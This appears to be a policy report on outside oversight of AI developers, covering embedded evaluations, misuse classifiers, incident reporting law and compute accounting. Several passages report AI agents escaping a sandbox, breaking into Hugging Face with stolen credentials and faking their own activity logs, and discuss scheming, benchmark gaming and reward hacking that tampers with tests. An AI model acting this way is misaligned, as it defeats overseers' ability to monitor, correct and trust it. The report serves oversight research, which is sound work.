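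Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This undercuts one of the main reasons for working inside a company, to find risks that arise before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers of the research will read them. The public will have to infer what it can about internal models from tests of released ones.

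Apollo describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as "meta-transparency". This right makes heavy redaction embarrassing for a company and lets Apollo warn readers when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence. Readers still can't know whether they would have reached the same conclusion from that evidence.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Three outside researchers also investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. They had six days to examine seven agreed questions, and they made no queries to the main model involved. Together they worked at most 18 person-days, about an eighth of the time METR's study at Anthropic took.

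Investigators can learn a lot from records of what a model did and wrote, especially about the order of events. To find out why the model acted as it did, they usually need to rerun it under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Without such experiments, an outside team can question the company's account of a model's motives but can do little to test a different one.

### Objections and the companies' replies

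Several critics object that the companies decide what evaluators may look at. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out things that an outsider would not think to ask about. But if someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which might deter an employee with a serious concern from speaking up.

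OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for giving formal statements about what they learn informally. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Letting assessors ask for more conversations answers only part of the criticism, because an employee can't raise a concern privately if the company has to approve the conversation.

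Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused. These protections are useful, but neither can force OpenAI to grant access. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its terms, which gives Transluce a reason to avoid a serious dispute during the pilot.

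The companies' main defence is that some information would help attackers or competitors. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses.

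This is a good reason to make evaluators use company hardware on company premises, as both programmes do, but a weaker reason to hide evidence from everyone else. A second auditor or a government institute could read the unredacted report under the same security rules and say whether it agreed with the conclusions. That would protect trade secrets about as well as the present arrangement, and readers would no longer have to rely on a single organisation.

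Very few organisations have been given access so far. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Because METR works at both companies, Anthropic's current partners and OpenAI's four assessors total six organisations. A small group is easier to vet, but it leaves few people able to notice mistakes by METR or Apollo.

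Better access would not settle every dispute, because experts may disagree about what the evidence means. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned to game the benchmark during training. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that more researchers can argue about it and develop better methods.

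METR's assessment supports this argument. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A financial auditor can often check confidential accounts against established rules and publish a short verdict. METR had no such rules, so other experts would have found the evidence unusually useful. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

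### Apollo's proposed standard

OpenAI published its expectations for outside assessors on 22 September. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that they include four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

Eight days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a design in which a developer makes specific safety claims and outsiders try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly. It applies to scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

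1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, the developer would detect it.

This partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies make no claims anyone can check. For example, a single confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use, though proving the claim is much harder. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempts, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one transcript in 1,000 contains one. In a million transcripts, that could still leave nearly 1,000 attempts. An automated search could cover every transcript, provided that it recognised subversion.

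The claim about detection therefore matters most, because clean records are weak evidence if a model can plan sabotage without revealing it. The methods for testing this claim are also the least settled, so Apollo's four-month pilot, which examines all four claims, will partly test the methods themselves.

Apollo would carry out some of the assessments it recommends, so it has an interest in their adoption. But it warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. The weight given to findings is the hardest of these conditions for outsiders to judge. Transluce's full report will reach a board committee, but its published terms do not require OpenAI to delay or stop anything in response to the findings.

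## How are AI systems in use monitored, and who can see the results?

Embedded evaluators see only a small part of what a company's models do. After release, a model may handle millions of conversations and agent runs, and the company that runs it holds most of the records. Outsiders usually learn about a problem only if the company reports it, a victim notices it or a journalist finds out.

### From a log entry to an outside report

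Suppose a customer's agent starts guessing passwords on a hospital's login page. The model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can log the account, the time, the model version, the text going in and out, and each action the agent requests. The log shows what happened at the hospital only through what the customer's software sent back to the model.

A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then scores the exchange for signs of misuse. Some classifiers run before the provider sends the reply and can block it. Others analyze whole conversations afterwards, which gives them more context but is too late to prevent the first harm.

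If the score is high enough, an employee may read the flagged passages. The text alone may not show whether the hospital hired the customer to test its security. The employee can dismiss the alarm, warn the customer, or suspend the account. The provider may also alert the hospital or the police. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but the provider decides whether to tell anyone outside the company about most other misuse.

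### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million agent runs a month and 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, is harmful. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the harmful runs raises 90 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless runs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real, even though the classifier classifies 99.9 percent of all runs correctly.

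Reviewers would need about 840 hours to read every alarm at five minutes each, or a month's work for five people. A classifier that caught 99 percent of harmful runs would add only nine true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would help the reviewers far more, because it would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

Providers can also have a slower, stronger model reread the flagged runs. If it keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones, reviewers get 81 real cases and about 100 false ones, which take 15 hours to read. But the provider now misses 19 harmful runs instead of 10. The second model may also make mistakes similar to the first's and so dismiss fewer of the false alarms. Anthropic used two stages like this in its second search for break-ins during its tests.

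The harmful runs that the first classifier misses are hard to count. In this example, 10 remain among nearly 10 million unflagged runs. If staff read 10,000 unflagged runs at random, they would have about a 1 percent chance of finding any of the 10. A company that reports no missed cases in such a sample has therefore shown very little about how many rare harms its classifier misses.

### Studying use without reading private conversations

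Providers can also look for patterns across many conversations without having employees read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system of this kind, which Anthropic built to study the use of its Claude models. It works as follows:

1. A model notes features of each conversation, such as the topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The system converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and uses these to group the conversations.
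3. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 10 million would cost about $4,900 at the same rate.

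Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts looked suspicious even though each conversation might have looked harmless on its own. Clio also showed where Anthropic's existing classifiers were flagging too much or too little.

Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal methods are hard to apply to detailed written summaries, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards and on tests. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether an attacker could extract private information from summaries like these, and gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

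That minimum protects individuals but can hide rare harms. If the 100 harmful runs in the earlier example covered several subjects, the group for each subject might be too small to keep. The runs could also go unnoticed in a large, mostly harmless group, such as ordinary security work. Grouped summaries are better for finding common or coordinated behaviour, so providers still need classifiers for rare, severe cases.

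The published Clio study also left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through an API, including the many companies that run their agents that way. Outsiders see only the results Anthropic chooses to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when the public would benefit.

### Tracing an agent to someone responsible

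An agent can affect people who have no relationship with its provider. If an agent books 300 hotel rooms when its user wanted three, the hotel needs to know whom to contact, and someone has to find out what went wrong.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems for such cases. These would link an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with others, and help people detect and undo harm. In the hotel example, the agent would present an identifier signed by its provider. The hotel's website would check the signature and save the identifier with the booking. If the hotel complained, the provider could use the identifier to find the run in its activity log.

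The log might show that the user typed the wrong number, that the agent misread it, or that a web page contained a misleading instruction. The hotel wouldn't need the user's name to cancel the booking. The provider could reveal the name only if a legal dispute required it, much as the authorities, but not passers-by, can trace a car's owner from its number plate.

Only parts of this system exist so far. Developers are closest to agreeing on identity credentials for agents, and many already use common protocols to connect agents with tools and with each other. But some popular agents ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors may access. Most monitoring tools work only within one company's system, and common formats for agents' activity records are still at an early stage.

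Identifiers also depend on cooperation. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so a voluntary identifier would probably not have exposed them. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A useful log therefore has to come from a separate system that the agent can't change.

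*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents. It also recommends rules on which data frontier developers must preserve. Without such rules, a company could delete records before investigators knew they needed them.

### What small developers can run themselves

A small company that builds a product on someone else's model can log its users' requests and screen them with a free safeguard model. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it may be the only party that can do this, because the model's developer never sees the traffic.

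Meta's Llama Guard models label a message as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes a policy written by the developer and explains how that policy applies to the message, so a children's homework service and a security company could use the same model with very different rules. ROOST, a nonprofit organisation founded in 2025, offers free tools for related tasks, including Osprey, which applies rules to activity on a platform, and Coop, which helps people review flagged content.

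The published error rates are much higher than the 0.1 percent in the earlier example. Meta reports that, in the company's own test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4 percent of safe English replies. On a different test, the newer Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of unsafe English messages and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones. A service with 100,000 harmless messages a month would get 4,000 false alarms at a 4 percent rate and 11,000 at an 11 percent rate. The real number could be lower, since test sets usually contain more borderline messages than ordinary traffic does.

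OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger version did so 46 percent of the time and the smaller one 44 percent. Because the measure is so strict, these scores don't mean that the models misjudge more than half of all messages. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on a complex risk.

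The smaller version runs on a chip with 16 GB of memory, and the larger needs one with about 80 GB. At the $2.50 per H100-hour used in earlier sections, running the larger one all month would cost about $1,800. Reviewing the alarms would probably cost more, since 4,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take 333 hours. A small team would therefore do better to block only the clearest cases automatically and read a sample of the rest. Before relying on any of these models, the team should measure the model's errors on a few hundred of the team's own messages.

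### Public databases and legal duties

Public databases collect cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news reports, while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both help people find repeated problems, such as similar chatbot failures at different companies. They can't show how often something happens, because journalists don't hear about every case and nobody knows the total number of uses. They will also probably miss failures that neither the company involved nor a victim has disclosed.

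Legal reporting duties are meant to fill that gap. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that members of the public can also report incidents, and that each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. The European Union's AI Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

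| | Public databases | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, often through news stories | Frontier developers, who must; the public, who may | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Harm or near-harm involving AI | Four types of "critical safety incident" | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
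| Deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who can read it | Everyone | The state's emergency office | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 reports don't go to the public. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that public-records laws don't apply to them, and that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) writes an anonymised annual summary for the governor and legislature. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state could therefore learn about some dangers before an incident.

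### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

In August 2026, a Cal OES official told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already examined the law's four types of incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and doubted that any applied.

Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and came nowhere near that amount. The fourth type requires no injury but has several conditions, all of which must hold:

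- The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding about faked logs makes the first condition easier to meet. The second is disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not designed the test to make models deceive it. Their reading fits the law's wording better. The third condition is still a serious obstacle, because better hacking skills don't by themselves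 show a higher risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

These conditions are circular, because a company has to report only if it already knows that a model was deceptive and that the risk has grown, but investigators often need a report before they can establish either. Reports also have to include little more than a date and a short summary. Officials would not have learned from these how OpenAI detected the breach, how long it took to respond, or whether there had been earlier warnings.

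New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way as California, so all three states have the same gap. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### What should companies have to report?

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, a state report recommended broader incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s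 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not yet made these recommendations law.

Broader reporting rules could send officials too many minor reports, just as a poor classifier sends reviewers too many false alarms. California will need a way to sort reports by importance, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main choices in putting SB 53 into practice. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short first notice, with a full report later if officials ask for one. Companies could report less urgent cases periodically and in aggregated form. GovAI also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This could encourage disclosure, but lawmakers would have to make sure it didn't excuse negligence.

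Even a stronger law for frontier developers would not cover many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for defining its scope by the money and computing power used in training. A smaller open-weight model with access to email and a bank account may do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang argue that the rules should consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and that businesses that deploy agents should also have to report incidents. They point out that there are no standards for describing AI incidents, so reports from different companies may be hard to compare.

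### Can outsiders see more without exposing users?

Conversations with AI systems can contain medical details, business plans and confessions, so giving outsiders general access to the logs would do serious harm. Sharing unreviewed alarms more widely would also do serious harm. In the earlier example, a company that sent every alarm to the police would report about 110 harmless runs for each harmful one. A person should therefore review an alarm before the company identifies a user to anyone else, except perhaps when a life is in immediate danger.

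Keeping records longer has a similar drawback. Investigators need logs from before an incident, but thieves could steal any stored conversation, and courts could demand it. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations on a fixed schedule and preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone suspects a serious incident. This would lose some evidence when a company takes months to notice a problem, as Anthropic did with its test incidents.

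Privacy is a much weaker reason to keep a company's own tests secret. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal hacking test, so the records of their actions should contain few, if any, customer conversations. Investigators could remove any data stolen from Hugging Face and still study how the models escaped and how the company responded. The remaining information is mostly about commercial and security matters, and a regulator can read it in confidence.

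## Can outsiders check how an AI company uses its computing power?

Outsiders can learn how much computing power an AI company uses more easily than what it uses that power for. AI chips come from very few manufacturers, fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, and someone pays for every hour of use. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. A company can also share its total computing use with less risk to its users than sharing chat logs, because the totals contain no private conversations. But a bill for computing time doesn't show whether the company spent that time making a model safer or more capable.

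### What a cloud provider can see

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their cloud providers already have records of how much computing power they use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI.

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect its data centres and the models in them | Stop a thief from copying a model's weights |
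| Record keeper | Store basic data on who uses how much compute | Help investigators trace an incident to a customer |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some of their claims | Confirm that a company reported a training run above a legal threshold |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Refuse to run an unlicensed model |

Governments already use banks in a similar way. To prevent money laundering, banks have to check who their customers are, keep records and block illegal payments.

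A provider's bills show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Basic technical data from the hardware can probably also show whether a customer was training a model or running one. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from users' requests rises and falls during the day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to tell the two apart without reading confidential data. A year later, Reuel and colleagues were less sure that such methods would work reliably.

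Neither kind of data shows the purpose of the work. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model twice on the same 64 chips, once to make it refuse to help with poisons and once to make it better at physics. The two jobs would look alike to the provider. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider can't currently check what kind of data went into a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

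Providers are also not always independent. Google and Meta run AI models on their own chips, so the record keeper and the customer are the same company. Other providers have close partnerships with AI companies, and enforcing rules might require them to cut off one of their largest customers. Epoch AI lists five companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so an auditor may have to add up records from several providers to get a total. A customer could also move work to a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential.

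### Turning GPU-hours into shares

The company itself knows what each job is for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an independent auditor verify the figures. This kind of compute accounting would work as follows:

1. The company logs every job, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the account or person responsible. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. For customers' requests, it identifies the model, the number of tokens and whether the results later go into training.
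2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability work.
4. The company estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use.
5. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and the auditor verifies them.

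Recording which agent started a job matters because agents now do much of the research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The table shows these steps applied to an imaginary company. An hour on a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100-hours, and an hour on an older one counts as 0.3.

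| Job | Chip | GPU-hours | H100-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | Newer | 200,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Testing better training methods | H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Answering customers | H100 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
| Checking for misuse | Older | 100,000 | 30,000 | 3% |
| Safety research | H100 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Idle | H100 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 7% |
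| Total | | 770,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

This company would report that 60 percent of its compute goes to capability work. If it counted raw GPU-hours instead, the figure would be 39 percent, because the training uses the newest chips. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates. Readers also need to know what each percentage is a share of, since safety research takes 5 percent of this company's total compute but 7.7 percent of its research compute.

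In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguities like these create loopholes in laws that depend on compute thresholds. They also want accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risks. For example, if the computing power a company used for safety tests counted towards a legal limit, it would have a reason to test less.

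In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to establish that the compute they can see matches what the company claims, and that there is no other compute hidden from them. Cloud providers' bills would help detect hidden compute, since their total should match the total in the company's log. To check the claims, an auditor could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether they are capability research, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests for government inspectors. In the table, one training job accounts for half the total.

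Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a company subject to a limit would be under pressure to underreport its capability work. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to get around the rules. That figure is an estimate based on reasoning about possible weaknesses, not on a trial.

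If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, it would equal 60,000 H100-hours in the table, more than the total for safety research. Outsiders could use accounts of that quality to tell whether capability work takes 60 percent or 20 percent of compute, but not whether safety research had grown from 4 percent to 8 percent.

False figures should also have consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's Senate Bill 53, and later in financial reports or other documents that carry real liability. Executives and boards would then have a personal reason to check the numbers before signing.

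### Evidence from the hardware

An auditor who doesn't trust a company's logs needs other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent sources of evidence, three of which rely on hardware. The paper covers agreements between states, so the methods must work even against a government determined to hide a violation. The methods apply only to very large projects, which use thousands of chips for several months.

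Security features inside the chips, related to the attestation that secure enclaves use, could log traces of what each chip runs. This would give the clearest view of any method, but the verifier would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and some chips already in use might need replacing.

Devices called network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, so that a verifier could compare the copy with what the declared job should produce. Engineers could add some versions to existing machines, but the strongest ones would require new hardware around the chips.

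Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and each draws 1 kilowatt when running, including cooling. The company declares that 8,000 are running and the rest are switched off, but the meter reads 9 megawatts instead of 8. The extra megawatt could be powering 1,000 undeclared chips, or the declared jobs could be using more power than the verifier expected. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use as an unsolved problem. To test whether the declared jobs are real, the verifier would also rerun parts of them on separate, trusted computers and compare the results.

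The other three sources are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and staff can explain what a computing job was for, which a power meter can't show. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company. A company would probably struggle to hide a large project falsely labelled as safety research, because its researchers would know what they were really working on.

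Many of the hardware methods do not exist yet, or no one has seriously tried to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the methods until research makes substantial progress. The methods could also expose trade secrets or give whoever runs them too much power, so the paper recommends strict limits on their scope. For now, an auditor would have to rely mostly on the company's own logs, cloud providers' bills and conversations with staff.

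### What companies have promised

Reliable accounts of how AI companies use their computing power would let outsiders check whether the companies keep their promises about safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, it dissolved the team in charge of this work. Baker and colleagues, citing press coverage from that year, write that some leading companies have put less into safety than they promised. OpenAI maintained that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was keeping the pledge. There appear to be no published accounts that could settle the question.

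The pledge also shrank relative to OpenAI as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of its 2023 compute would equal about 1 percent of its 2027 compute. Outsiders can check a pledge only if it specifies the total, the period and the kinds of work that count.

Anthropic has published an estimate of the compute it used for safety work, rather than a pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used an estimated 6 percent of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, while research driven by AI used about 12 percent. If research and development used 70 percent of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used about 4 percent of the total.

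A single week may not be typical, particularly if a large training run started or ended near it. Anthropic also decided what counted as safety work. According to IT之家, the company cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the total effort. A team of 50 people who read transcripts could do valuable work while using very little compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these.

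Some researchers want a much larger share. A 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The quarter is the midpoint of ptd's estimate that nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety. A power plant's building costs are little guide to how much compute safety researchers could use well, so the number is better understood as a starting point for negotiation. The two proposed shares also aren't directly comparable, because a research budget can pay for salaries as well as compute.

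### Using the figures to slow development

Many people who want compute accounts hope to use them to slow the development of more capable AI. A company could, for example, accept a limit on the share of its compute that goes to capability research. Rivals would be more willing to accept the same limit if they could see that the company was keeping to it.

Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate this in the blog version of their proposal with a company that cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities from 66 to 20 percent and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI) by a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

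Lifland argues that limits on compute should cover everyday research as well as large training runs. If a company had to wait six months before its next big run but kept inventing better training methods while it waited, the next model could be a sudden leap in capability. IFP, a US think tank, would prefer to require companies to move resources out of automated AI research only if that research passed a threshold for severe risk. Both approaches would need records that separate capability research from other work.

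### Who should give up compute for safety?

If a company devotes more of its chips to safety, it has to take them from something else. Gan models this choice by dividing a company's compute into three shares: x for capability research, s for safety research and i for serving customers. Every unit goes to exactly one use, so

x + s + i = 1.

The model starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. To raise the safety share to 15 percent, the company has to take 10 percentage points from the other two.

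Taking compute from customers reduces their service in the meantime but doesn't slow development, whereas taking it from capability research delays every new AI model. In the mathematical model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 percent of what it would otherwise be. Because the company's total compute doubles every six months, this delays the end of an 18-month development period by only 4.1 months.

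A delay has mixed effects on safety. Researchers get more time to learn how to control each level of capability before it arrives, but people are exposed for longer to the risks of the models already in use. Customers wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will free when it finishes. If customers would get more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the research finishes, they benefit a lot from it finishing early, and taking the extra safety compute from their current share does less harm. Below that threshold, the company should take some from capability research as well.

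Gan calculates the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, as

P = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the danger added up over the development period. At the starting shares, P is 75 percent, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Gan then lets the regulator take up to 11.5 percent of the value of customers' services during that period. With constant shares, this pays for an increase in safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, while customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. Customers lose proportionally less value than compute, because the model assumes that the company drops the least valuable uses.

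The regulator does better by spending more of the safety compute early, since knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 51 percent and H falls to about 0.71, so the plan removes roughly half the danger. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

These percentages describe an imagined scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Dean and Larsen's proposal, and treats it as the upper end of a range. The benefit of safety research is also a judgement, which Gan sets so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability from 75 to 40 percent. If a year of safety research helps less than that, the probability would not fall as far as 51 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches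 the final level of capability, and that a regulator can see and enforce how the company divides its compute.

The choice of who pays also depends on how compute is divided at the start. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it frees. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Some of that may have gone to free users, safety work or idle machines, so the accounts don't prove that capability research took more than 64 percent, though a verified disclosure could.

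### Which research counts as safety research?

Gan's equation treats s and x as separate, but real projects often contribute to both. Suppose a company trains a model on programming tasks and tries out a new detector for reward hacking. If the detector works, the model stops tampering with the tests, which makes it safer. It also has to learn to solve the problems properly, so it gets better at programming.

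Dean and Larsen's rule counts this project as capability work. If it were the only safety project in the earlier table, the company's safety share would fall from 5 percent to zero and its capability share would rise to 65 percent. Under a cap, the detector would have to compete for chips with ordinary capability research. The company might cancel it, or choose safety projects that have little to do with how it trains its models. A looser rule would allow the detector but also let the company pass off ordinary training as safety work, which CAIS tries to prevent on its own cluster.

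Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies reorganise or relabel their work to avoid the limit. Experts should also largely agree on how to apply it. Counting everything a company does as capability work would meet all three, but would leave no compute for safety research or customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some narrow kinds of work and accept that a perfect line isn't feasible. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI.

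This preference makes sense for verifying a slowdown. It is less suitable for checking a promise to use a quarter of compute for safety, because a company could keep the promise and still appear to fall short. The two purposes may need separate figures, with projects that serve both aims in their own category so that readers can calculate the safety share with and without them.

A project's purpose can also change after the company has reported it. A team might build a set of hacking tasks in March to test whether a model is dangerous, and another team might use the same tasks in June to train the model's successor. The auditor would then have to correct the March figures, and could do so only if the log records where the later training data came from.

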